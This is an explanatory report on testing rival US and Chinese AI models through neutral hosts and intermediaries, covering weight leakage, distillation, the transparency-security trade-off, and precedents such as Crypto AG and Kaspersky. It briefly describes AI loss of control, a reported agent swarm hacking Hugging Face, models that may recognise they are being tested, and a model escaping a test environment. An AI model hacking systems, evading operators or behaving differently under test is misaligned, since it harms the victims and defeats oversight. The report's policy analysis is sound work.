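# Neutral hosts and intermediaries for testing AI models between rival powers

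## What it means to test a rival's AI model through a third party

Third-party testing between rival powers is a proposed way for one state to learn whether another state's most capable AI models are dangerous, without either state revealing its secrets. A neutral country, an international body, an independent laboratory or a sealed computing system would act as the intermediary, sharing a result and withholding everything else. The most important case is the United States and China, whose companies make the most powerful models. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI risk. As of early December, no agreement between them to test each other's closed models, jointly or through a third party, was publicly known.

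### Models, weights and access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) names two examples, Mythos from the American company Anthropic and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reports that observers see China as slightly behind. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out tasks on a computer, so it has no single purpose from which a tester could infer what harm it could do.

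Training a model produces a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The program that runs them is fairly ordinary by comparison, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights on their own servers and sell only the use of the model, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their strongest models, but the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. American officials who worry about a published Chinese model can therefore download it and test it at home without asking anyone, which Chinese officials cannot do with Mythos. Both sides still have reason to worry about closed models,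 because a company that publishes one model may hold back a stronger one, and an army may use a version that the public never sees.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. To test whether a model could break into a company's computer network unaided, for example, testers build a practice network, give the model the tools a human intruder would have, limit its time and computing power, and run the attempt many times. They then compare its progress with a threshold they set beforehand, or with the progress of human specialists. A success is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't. The testers may have given poor instructions or too little time, or the developer may have trained the model to refuse such work, and somebody else could undo that training. A rival who was not present therefore also has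 to be satisfied that the testers tried hard enough.

It also depends on what the testers could access. With black-box access, they send inputs and read outputs, as a paying customer does. They cannot see whether a separate filter blocked an answer, and they must trust the developer that they are testing the right model. With white-box access, they can work with the weights themselves. They can retrain the model slightly to remove its refusals and see what it can do without them, or examine its internal activity for signs that it recognises it is being tested. This requires the weights to be on a machine that the testers can access.

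These terms are independent of the distinction between open and closed weights, which concerns what the developer publishes. A company could give four people white-box access in a guarded room and its model would still be closed. In some intermediate arrangements, the developer's own engineers run white-box experiments at a tester's request and report the results. The weights stay with the developer, but the tester has to trust the developer's report.

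### Why a rival would want the test, and why nobody hands the model over

The sending side is the state or company whose model is being tested, even if the model is never moved. The checking side is the rival that wants assurance about the model. In a reciprocal deal, each would play both roles.

The checking side may fear loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and evades their attempts to stop it. Lim and Kok report that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, models that use software tools on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. The developer and the victim were both American companies, but the same kind of attack could happen across borders.

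Deliberate cyberattacks are a more immediate worry for governments. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Nikkei report from before the September talks that American officials planned to raise AI-directed attacks and the misuse of agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. The two sides' interests diverge on this issue. A government has its own reasons to want to know that its companies' models will stay under control, but it may be content for them to be good at breaking into foreign networks, and would prefer that other countries not know how good they are.

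The fear with biological weapons is that a model could guide someone without specialist training through making a dangerous pathogen. That person might live anywhere, and an outbreak would not stay where it began. To assess this danger, the side doing the checking needs to know how much dangerous knowledge the model contains, how reliably it refuses to share it, and how much effort it takes to get around the refusals. If the weights are open, getting around them probably takes little effort, since anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the refusals away.

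In the simplest test, the sending side would hand over a copy of the model's weights and let the checking side do as it likes with them. No developer of a closed frontier model has reason to agree to that. The checking side could run the model for its own purposes, remove its safeguards, or study it for weaknesses to use against the sending side's own systems. A promise to delete the file afterwards would give little assurance, because nobody can prove that no second copy exists. Relations are also tense. In September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models through their outputs, an accusation that China calls groundless.

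Chinese export controls may soon add an obstacle to such tests. Two Chinese ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export-control list, EconoTimes reported in November in *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. The ministries cited the risk that AI technology could escape control or spread improperly, and said that normal international exchange would continue. If the final list covers model weights, a Chinese company might need its government's permission to send a model to a test centre abroad.

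Even friendlier rivals find it hard to arrange tests of each other's models. *AISN #82*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes how Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Testing an unreleased model in a rival state is much harder, since these two companies are in the same country and their models were already on sale.

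The information that would reassure a rival about a model is also intelligence about it. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials argued for the renewed dialogue in July partly because it would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That may be a good argument in Washington, but it gives a Chinese official who reads it a reason to withhold the model from outside testing.

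### Host, operator and enclosure

An intermediary is any third party, human or technical, between the sending side and the checking side. The term covers three different jobs, and an intermediary can do one well and another badly.

The host state provides the territory and the legal system. Its government decides who may enter the building, whether a court or the police can seize the machines, and what happens to a visiting engineer accused of spying. A country such as Singapore could do this without employing any testers.

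The operator runs the test. Its staff choose or receive the tasks, set up the model, score the attempts and record the result. The side sending the model will worry that one of them will steal something, while the side checking it will worry that they are not very skilled or will go easy on the model. Both sides can have such doubts about an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models (the American one is CAISI), because even though it may have the skill, it answers to a government.

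The remaining job is to enclose the model by holding its weights on equipment that releases only an agreed result. The simplest enclosure is a computer in a locked room with no network connection. More ambitious designs rely on chips that hide the data from the machine's owner. A machine is attractive because it has no loyalties, but people designed, manufactured and inspected it, and each side has to trust those people or check their work.

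A national institute that loads a foreign company's model onto its own servers, in its own capital, is the host, operator and enclosure, at least if the institute and its government count as one party. The roles can also be split, and then each can fail separately. For example, an American model could be held in a neutral country, where an international team tests it on a machine that Chinese and American engineers took apart beforehand. If the neutral country's intelligence service breaks in, the host has failed, but the enclosure may still protect the weights. An incompetent team could produce a worthless result even if the weights stay safe.

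A job can also shrink or disappear. If the sealed machine stands in the sending side's own data centre, there is no neutral territory, and the enclosure has to do the host's job as well. If the test runs automatically, the operator is in effect whoever wrote the program. The proposal to "let a neutral country test the models" therefore specifies the host but leaves open who runs the test and what holds the weights.

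Chairing or accommodating talks is different from holding a rival's model for testing. Stanciuc reports that JPMorgan lent its Manhattan headquarters to American and Chinese negotiators for talks on September 20, because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of midtown, and that the bank took no part in the talks. Governments that convene summits provide much more, including a reputation that both delegations can accept, but they receive no model that they could lose. A good record as a convener shows that both sides are willing to attend, but it is weak evidence that the convener could guard a two-terabyte model from the intelligence services of two great powers.

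### Where the US-China talks stood in early December 2026

In Beijing in May 2026, President Trump and President Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. At the Manhattan meeting, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, proposed to Vice-Premier He Lifeng that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent presented this as a channel for communication, well short of a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue China has most consistently wanted to reopen, were not up for discussion.

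The Washington summit followed within days. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote on September 25 that it had ended without a formal AI agreement (*Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Late that night the White House issued a fact sheet announcing a dialogue and an incident channel (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, confirmed both the next day (*Urgent*, 2026). ABC News described the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement on the summit as light on details (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

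*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "SI" wherever the Chinese one uses "AI". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all artificial intelligence. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term. The difference is harmless in a promise to talk, but it could do real damage in a testing agreement, which would have to define the models it covered.

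Little is public about how the channel would work. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found in mid-November that public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel's merit is that it can begin without strategic trust and requires only an admission of shared vulnerability. But Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Such a channel also carries what a government chooses to report, usually after something has gone wrong, while a test is supposed to produce evidence that does not depend on that choice.

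In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the closest the talks came to testing. Under such an exchange, each country would continue to test its own models and tell the other how it does so. Neither would send its models abroad or check the other's results. The exchange might still be useful groundwork, since the two governments are unlikely to agree on who should run a test until they agree on what a good test looks like.

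When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This aggregator's summary adds that the United States had tightened its limits on AI chip exports just before the meeting. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), from the same day, gives a cooler impression. Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government has explained how that would work in practice. A model evaluation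 could not verify the promise anyway, because it concerns how an army makes decisions, and an army could use the same model whether or not it kept the promise.

China's reservations are mostly about who writes the rules. The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) reported that Xi spoke at the White House in September of keeping AI "always under human control", while Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Yet Chinese officials object to measures that could stop their companies from catching up. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for a safety slowdown and described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticized "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*,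 reads the Chinese position as a demand for an equal say when governments set AI standards. If that is right, holding tests in a neutral country such as Singapore would not be enough, because China would still object to American tasks and pass marks.

Trump is reluctant for a different reason. He said in September that he hesitated to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and a test that might delay a release is that kind of guardrail. The two leaders were due to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

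## What a test can leak, and when an intermediary reduces the risk

If Washington and Beijing agreed to a test, each would have to work out what the test could reveal. The model's weights are the most valuable secret at risk, but the testing side's questions also reveal what it knows about weapons. What each side can see depends mainly on where the model runs.

### Five things at risk, in three places

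In a remote test, the model stays on the sending side's servers and the checking side queries it over a network. The model can instead run at the checking side's site or at a third party's.

| At risk | Remote test on the sending side's servers | Test at the checking side's site | Test at a third party's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay where they are | The checking side can copy them | The operator, the host state or an intruder can copy them |
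| Outputs | The checking side collects them, but the developer can count and limit them | The checking side can produce as many as it likes | The operator collects them and can withhold them |
| Test questions | The developer can read them in its logs | Stay with the checking side | The operator can read them, but the developer need not |
| Staff and network | The two sides have little contact | Visiting engineers see the site, and local spies can approach them | Spies from both sides can approach the operator's staff |
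| Result | Both sides can work it out | The checking side knows all of it | The operator knows all of it and can release a part |

A test can leak because the model's weights and the test questions have to be on the same machine, and whoever controls that machine can read both. Designers of sealed computing systems hope to prevent this, but without such a system, every choice of site exposes the weights, the questions or both.

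Moving the weights is the most dangerous step. A remote tester cannot download the model, and the developer can slow the queries down or cut the connection. To run the same test at a neutral centre, the developer has to send a second copy abroad, which adds to the risk of theft at home. Over a 10-gigabit link, which is ordinary in a data centre, an intruder could copy a two-terabyte model in under half an hour, and nobody could get it back. Even an honest and competent centre can therefore expose the weights more than remote queries would, though less than sending them to the rival would. The checking side may still ask for the move, because remote queries usually give it only black-box access.

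A model's outputs can also leak its abilities, because developers can train a weaker model on them, a technique called distillation. The American and Chinese governments are already in a dispute over this. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models "at an industrial scale" since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies described millions of exchanges with models such as Claude and ChatGPT, spread over many accounts and platforms to avoid detection, and acknowledged that distillation also has legitimate uses. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".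 The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this claim is hedged and does not allege that Beijing directed the campaigns. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations, argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened to retaliate if Washington acts against Chinese firms. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength".

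How much a test would leak in this way depends on its size and subject. Distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, but it can pass on selected skills, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used them to further train one of Alibaba's models. A thorough evaluation could easily produce that many answers. American companies complain about much larger campaigns. Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude to Chinese laboratories, according to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law. A test of a few thousand questions would probably give away some skill in its subject and little else. If the subject is hacking, though, that may be the skill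 the developer most wants to protect.

Developers can reduce this leak, but their methods interfere with testing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic have helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship model. The American agencies also suggested that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. If a developer did this to a rival's testers, the testers could underrate the model and have no way of knowing. An operator that both sides accepted could receive the full, unaltered answers and pass on only a score.

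A remote test, run on the developer's servers, keeps the model's weights private but exposes the test questions. Suppose American officials want to know whether a Chinese model could help someone make a biological weapon. Good questions concentrate on the steps where an amateur usually fails, so the questions alone reveal what American specialists consider the main obstacles. The developer can read them, and so can any Chinese agency with access to its logs. The Americans could leave out everything classified, but they would then learn less about the danger that prompted the test.

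Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival specifically, reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, or create an opportunity for sabotage. They think evaluations are unlikely to advance capabilities everywhere, since testers measure a model rather than improve it. Helping the rival is a more serious worry. Testers have prompts and techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and a developer who watches them can use the same techniques on its own models. A precise score for a dangerous ability could also guide a developer trying to build that ability. Tests could reveal secrets about other technology mainly when they cover subjects such as cyberattack, and hardly at all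 when they check for biased answers.

Joint exercises create an opportunity for sabotage when each side gets privileged access to the other's models or test systems and could tamper with them. Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations as a harder area for cooperation than shared protocols or research on verification, though they do not advise against cooperating on them. Most of the risks that concern them arise from direct contact between the two rivals. An intermediary running the test could remove much of that contact by holding questions that the developer never sees and answers that the checking side never sees. But it would then know more about the test than either government, which would make its staff obvious targets for bribery.

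The test site's network needs protection from the model as well as from spies. Testing a model's hacking ability means running a model that may be good at breaking into networks on the site's own computers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, no site can assume that a model will stay inside its test environment. A model that escaped might reach the other side's test questions or models.

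### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms-control negotiators have struggled for a century with inspections that reveal too much. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this problem mathematically. In the model, one state could arm in secret, and another wants to be sure that it does not. Inspections have a chance *t* of catching secret arming in a given period. A deal needs *t* to be high enough to deter cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. But inspectors also see other things, such as how well a base is defended, and above some value of *t* the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping to the deal. The security requirement is that *t* stays below that value.

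If *t*min is the lowest value that deters cheating and *t*max is the highest that is still safe for the inspected state, a deal is possible only when

*t*min ≤ *t*max

*t*min rises with how fast a state can arm in secret and how much it would gain by doing so. *t*max is lower when more secrets lie near the thing under inspection. If inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, the upper limit would disappear, and in the model the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

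In the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, the American minimum for inspections was higher than the Soviet maximum, to use Coe and Vaynman's terms. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban required inspections on the ground, which were also opportunities for espionage. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not technical calculations. Disagreements about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty were also obstacles. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections.

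Negotiators can sometimes close such a gap by making an inspection reveal less. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. American officials later concluded that they could not accept such inspections themselves. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, they proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were exaggerating the danger of inspections, and the two countries signed a treaty without handing the inspections to a neutral party.

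A frontier model is harder to protect during an inspection than a missile, because a tester who copies the weights has the model itself. Even very narrow results can reveal something if there are enough of them. Daley, writing about monitoring the training of models, warns that a series of bare compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival could store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. Similarly, the dates on which a company submitted its models for testing could reveal its release schedule.

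Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could, in principle, remove the trade-off. A state could give a monitor all the access it needed, and the monitor would tell the rival only whether that state was complying. But both sides must trust the monitor to be able and willing to do its job, and a state may fear that the monitor favours the other side.

### Szabo's objection to trusted third parties

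In *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* (2001), the computer scientist Nick Szabo thinks that the word "trust" hides the difficulty. Designers of a security system are tempted to assume that an honest third party will handle whatever the system cannot guarantee, but that assumption does not remove the danger. Somebody still has to hire the third party's staff, supervise them and audit their work, and Szabo argues that most of the system's cost and risk ends up there.

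His main example is the certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. Early authorities charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the encryption software cost users a few dollars, and the companies' identity checks were much more vulnerable to attack than the encryption. Szabo therefore recommends replacing "trusts" with "is vulnerable to", a change he credits to Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others. "Both governments trust the test centre" then becomes "both governments are vulnerable to the test centre", which will make a negotiator want to know who works there.

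The best reply to Szabo is that a direct test makes a government vulnerable to its rival, which is usually worse than being vulnerable to an intermediary. He accepts that every security protocol has holes, and that established third parties such as Visa let strangers do business with one another. He mostly objects to third parties invented for a new purpose, though an AI test centre would be one of these. He also describes ways to reduce the vulnerability, such as dividing a job among several parties so that no single one can betray everybody.

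Under Szabo's argument, an intermediary can still be justified, but anyone who proposes one must show that it creates a smaller security risk than the one it removes. Where the existing risk is slight, Szabo would accept it and save the expense of an intermediary. A remote test for biased answers, for example, puts so little at risk that a neutral centre could hardly make it safer.

### A break-even formula

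Let *d* be the probability that a direct test, with no intermediary, leaks a particular secret. In a mediated test the secret can leak through the results, with probability *r*, or because someone has compromised the intermediary, with probability *m*. If the two events are independent, the probability that neither happens is (1 − *r*)(1 − *m*). The intermediary therefore helps only when

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *m*) < *d*

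The probabilities in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a direct test has a 10% chance of leaking (*d*), the results of a mediated test have a 1% chance of leaking (*r*), and the intermediary has a 6% chance of being compromised (*m*). The total risk with the intermediary is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.94, or 6.9%, which is lower than the risk of a direct test. If *m* is 12%, the total is 12.9%, and both sides would be safer testing directly. The break-even value of *m* is (*d* − *r*)/(1 − *r*), or about 9.1% here.

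Each secret needs its own calculation because *d* varies so much between secrets. If remote queries give a thief only a 0.5% chance of getting the weights, moving the weights to the neutral centre, which has a 6% chance of compromise, multiplies that risk by at least twelve. If the developer has a 90% chance of reading and using the test questions when the test runs on its own servers, the centre cuts that risk to about 7%. The centre therefore protects the tester's questions but puts the developer's weights at greater risk, so the developer has little reason to agree unless its rival submits a model on the same terms.

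Stolen model weights are also harder to replace than stolen test questions. Losing the questions is serious, but the checking side can write new ones, while a developer whose weights are stolen can only train another model. A government comparing two arrangements would have to multiply the probability of each leak by the damage it would do, and a small chance of losing the weights could be worse than a large chance of losing the questions.

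The formula's greatest weakness is that nobody knows *m*. Suppose a centre had run 32 tests without a known theft. If its true risk per test were at the break-even value of 9.1%, the chance of no thefts in 32 tests would be only about one in twenty, so the record would be fairly good evidence that the risk was lower. But 32 frontier models could take years to test, and any theft that nobody noticed would count as a success, which matters because intelligence services try not to be noticed. A government choosing between a centre with a 6% risk and one with a 12% risk probably couldn't tell which was which.

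### When the risks are not independent

The two leaks may have a common cause. An engineer who takes a bribe might copy the weights and also slip extra information into the results. For a single test, this hardly changes the total risk, which stays below 10% in the first example. It would be 6% if the weights leaked every time the results did, and 7% if the two leaks never happened together.

When one centre tests many models, a single cause can compromise them all. Suppose a centre tests ten models. If each test carried an independent 6% risk of compromise, there would be a 46% chance of losing at least one model, but very little chance of losing all ten. If there were instead a 6% risk that one hidden device or disloyal engineer would expose every model, a loss would be less likely, but it would include all ten. The average loss is 0.6 of a model in both cases. A government that could bear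 to lose one model but not ten might therefore prefer to spread its tests over several centres, even though it would probably suffer a loss more often.

A reciprocal deal makes the centre more attractive to spies. If an American and a Chinese model sit in the same building, a third country's intelligence service can steal both in one operation. Suppose this service would not have tried to steal one model, but tries for two with a 5% chance of success, independent of the 6% risk from everyone else. The chance that someone compromises the centre rises to 10.7%, and the total risk, including the 1% for the results, rises to 11.6%. The centre is then riskier than a direct test, though it was safer when it held only one model.

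Each government would also have a good excuse to send people inside to inspect the arrangements for its own model. Some of those people might be spies, as some of the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq were. But both governments would have a reason to help protect the building, and either one that installed a back door would risk letting someone else in to steal its own model.

The centre could hold one model at a time and destroy its storage drives between tests. A single theft would then expose less, but one side would have to hand over its model first and trust the other to do the same.

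## What a neutral state can and cannot guarantee as host

A host state can offer both rivals premises, safe entry, legal immunity and protection from spies. These protections make it harder for one rival to steal from the other, but both remain vulnerable to the host's own officials, judges, spies and suppliers.

### What the host supplies

The host buys most of the centre's electricity, telecoms and computers from companies it does not control. If the centre rents servers from an American cloud company, an American court can use a valid warrant to make the company hand over the data, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 covers all data that American providers control, wherever they store it. A Chinese supplier would worry the American side just as much, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work. A centre that owns its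 servers and keeps them off every network avoids most of this risk, but it must still trust the companies that made the chips.

Engineers from both sides must be able to enter and leave the country. In 2015 Swiss police arrested seven football officials in Zurich because American prosecutors wanted them on corruption charges. A Chinese engineer inspecting a test machine could fear the same treatment if American prosecutors alleged theft of trade secrets. The host government can promise safe conduct, but the engineer then depends on the government to keep that promise under pressure and on local courts to respect it.

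The closest existing arrangement for legal immunity is probably Estonia's "data embassy". Under a 2017 treaty, Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in a Luxembourg data centre, in rooms that Luxembourg's authorities may not enter without Estonian permission. A similar treaty could cover a model's weights, and international organisations already have comparable immunities. But Estonia and Luxembourg are allies, and the data belong to the Estonian state. A treaty covering a private company's model, with a rival's specialists in the building, would have to settle who may enter when the two sides disagree.

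Lawsuits are a more ordinary danger than police raids. An AI developer's creditor or opponent in court might ask a local judge to freeze the machine or order a copy of the model file as evidence. The host's parliament can prohibit such orders by statute, but both sides must then trust the host's judges to apply it. The statute cannot protect the developer at home, where a judge can still order it to produce the same file.

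Counterintelligence is the hardest form of protection to accept from a host. The host's security service would vet the staff, search the building for bugs and watch for foreign agents, and the access it needs to do this would also make theft easy. Small states' security services also rely on information from those of larger states, one of which may be the rival's.

### Neutral, non-aligned or merely friendly

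Legal neutrality is a status in the law of war. Under the Hague Conventions of 1907, a neutral state stays out of a war and doesn't let either side move troops across its territory. It need not stop the warring states from using its telegraph lines, but any restriction must apply to both equally. Permanently neutral states such as Switzerland and Austria also stay out of military alliances in peacetime. These rules barely cover espionage between two powers at peace, and they don't cover AI models at all.

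Non-alignment is a policy of staying out of the great powers' blocs, and a government can change it whenever it likes. Good relations with both sides commit a government to even less. Singapore, for example, is on good terms with Washington and Beijing but isn't legally neutral. A test centre needs a host that would refuse an improper request from whichever power it depends on more, and legal neutrality, non-alignment and good relations don't guarantee that, even together.

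### Crypto AG and what the Swiss authorities knew

Crypto AG, a Swiss manufacturer of cipher machines, supplied some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm*. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company. It exported some machines with strong encryption and others with encryption that an intelligence service could feasibly break.

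*Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary committee that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services, is the best evidence on what Swiss officials knew about Crypto AG. From autumn 1993, the Swiss foreign intelligence service knew that foreign services owned the company and that it was exporting machines with weak encryption. The Swiss service collected technical details and customer lists so that it could break that encryption itself, and later secured this information with the agreement of the American services. The committee regards that as cooperation between intelligence services and concludes that the Swiss authorities share responsibility for what the company did.

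At any one time, only the head of the intelligence service and one or two colleagues knew the secret. The federal police investigated Crypto AG in 1994 and 1995, after Iran had jailed one of its salesmen. The intelligence service told the police it had no indication that foreign services were behind the company, and the police gave up without establishing who owned it. In 2017 the director of the successor service refused to accept a written note on the matter. No defence minister heard of the operation until August 2019, when journalists were already working on the story. If a Swiss defence minister had assured Iran in 1995 that no foreign service controlled Crypto AG, the minister would have been wrong without knowing it.

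Such an operation would still have been legal when the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation reported. The Swiss intelligence service and a foreign one may jointly use a company in Switzerland to gather information about other countries, and the Swiss ban on spying against foreign states then does not apply to the foreign service. Swiss law also does not provide for equal treatment of foreign states in intelligence matters. The committee accepts all this, but thinks that politicians should weigh the consequences beforehand.

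Whether Switzerland broke the law of neutrality is disputed. Swissinfo quotes Oliver Diggelmann, an expert on international law, who sees a clear violation because Switzerland was "a sidekick for America's spying activities". The political scientist Laurent Goetschel says the question is relevant only if the authorities knew. A government choosing a site for its model doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the CIA's customers lost their secrets whether or not Switzerland broke the law.

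Crypto AG is an imperfect precedent, because Switzerland never vouched for the machines to foreign buyers. With a test centre, it would sign an agreement and have much more to lose by breaking it. Still, an intelligence service that kept its own ministers uninformed for a quarter of a century might also ignore an agreement those ministers had signed. The company never supplied Swiss officials with a weak machine. The committee considers it important that these officials could check the machines they bought and even influence the design, because the company developed and built them in Switzerland. Two rivals using a neutral test centre would be wise to do their own checks too.

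### Kaspersky's servers in Zurich

Kaspersky, a Moscow-based antivirus company, tried to ease suspicion by moving the processing of many foreign customers' data to Zurich. The United States still banned its antivirus and security products in June 2024. New sales had to stop by July 20 and updates by September 29.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) acknowledges that threat data from Kaspersky's North American users sat on Swiss servers, but lists this among the company's foreign connections. Its main argument is that Kaspersky's staff in Russia could misuse their access to customers' computers. The chief executive and many of the engineers were there, and Russian law obliged the company to help the FSB, the Russian security service, on request, which Kaspersky did not dispute. Antivirus software runs at the core of a computer's operating system, so those engineers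 could in principle read a customer's files, install malware or hold back an update. They could also tell Russian hackers which machines had which weaknesses.

Kaspersky offered to change its American operations and staffing. The Bureau replied that employees in Russia would still have remote access and that managers could rewrite the company's internal data rules at any time. Kaspersky denied being a threat (Associated Press, *Cybersecurity firm Kaspersky denies that it is a security threat*, 2024). The published decision is based on what Russia could make the company do. The detailed answer to Kaspersky's proposals is in a confidential appendix, so outsiders cannot judge how good the proposals were.

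A test centre could avoid much of this problem. Antivirus software depends on constant updates from its maker, but a centre can load a model once, disconnect the machine and allow no changes until the test is over. If engineers in California or Beijing keep remote access to fix faults, however, the centre has the same problem as Kaspersky, and a Swiss location will not reassure the rival power. The Bureau's reasoning would also apply to an operator whose key staff live under a rival's laws.

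### An East-West institute near Vienna

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) brought American and Soviet scientists together to study shared problems such as energy and pollution. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) traces the institute to a 1966 proposal by President Johnson. Twelve national scientific organisations founded it in 1972, with government money. American negotiators preferred London or Paris, where they expected to find more scientific talent. The Soviets wanted Vienna, partly because Austria was neutral but also because it was cheap, close and seldom had strikes.

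To guard against spying, the founders gave the director control of hiring, which made it harder for governments to place agents, and banned confidential research so that there would be nothing secret to find. The first director, Howard Raiffa, never locked his office. He suspected some of his staff of intelligence work and tolerated it. McDonald thinks the suspected Soviets and East Europeans were mostly watching their own countrymen.

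In 1981 a British magazine alleged that Arkady Belozerov, the institute's Soviet secretary, was involved in espionage about North Sea oil. He denied it, but resigned at once and went home because the allegation alone could harm the institute. McDonald's history contains no proof of the charge.

The American withdrawal had several causes. In a newspaper column, the scientist Donella Meadows (1987) recalls that the first explanation was Soviet spying, which she calls laughable because the institute's work was open and its computers were antiquated. According to McDonald, however, the National Science Foundation cited other priorities, a lack of Soviet reciprocity and poor research when it cut the institute's money in 1981, and the administration added national security in its next budget. But the foundation's October 1981 memo, *U.S. Withdrawal from IIASA*, refers to a classified memorandum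 on withdrawal from September, so security may have played a part before then. The National Academy of Sciences, the institute's American member, reviewed classified documents and still wanted to stay. The White House refused in March 1982, citing Soviet abuse of the institute and martial law in Poland.

Austria's neutrality did not stop the US government from withdrawing from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA). The Ronald Reagan Library's file list, *IIASA (International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis)*, includes a memo about a reply to the Austrian chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, on the withdrawal, so he had evidently raised it with Washington. American membership survived because it did not belong to the government. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took it over in January 1983 and raised $1.15 million in the first year, 57% of the dues. The Royal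 Society, Britain's member, left and never returned, and the Soviet Union nearly left too.

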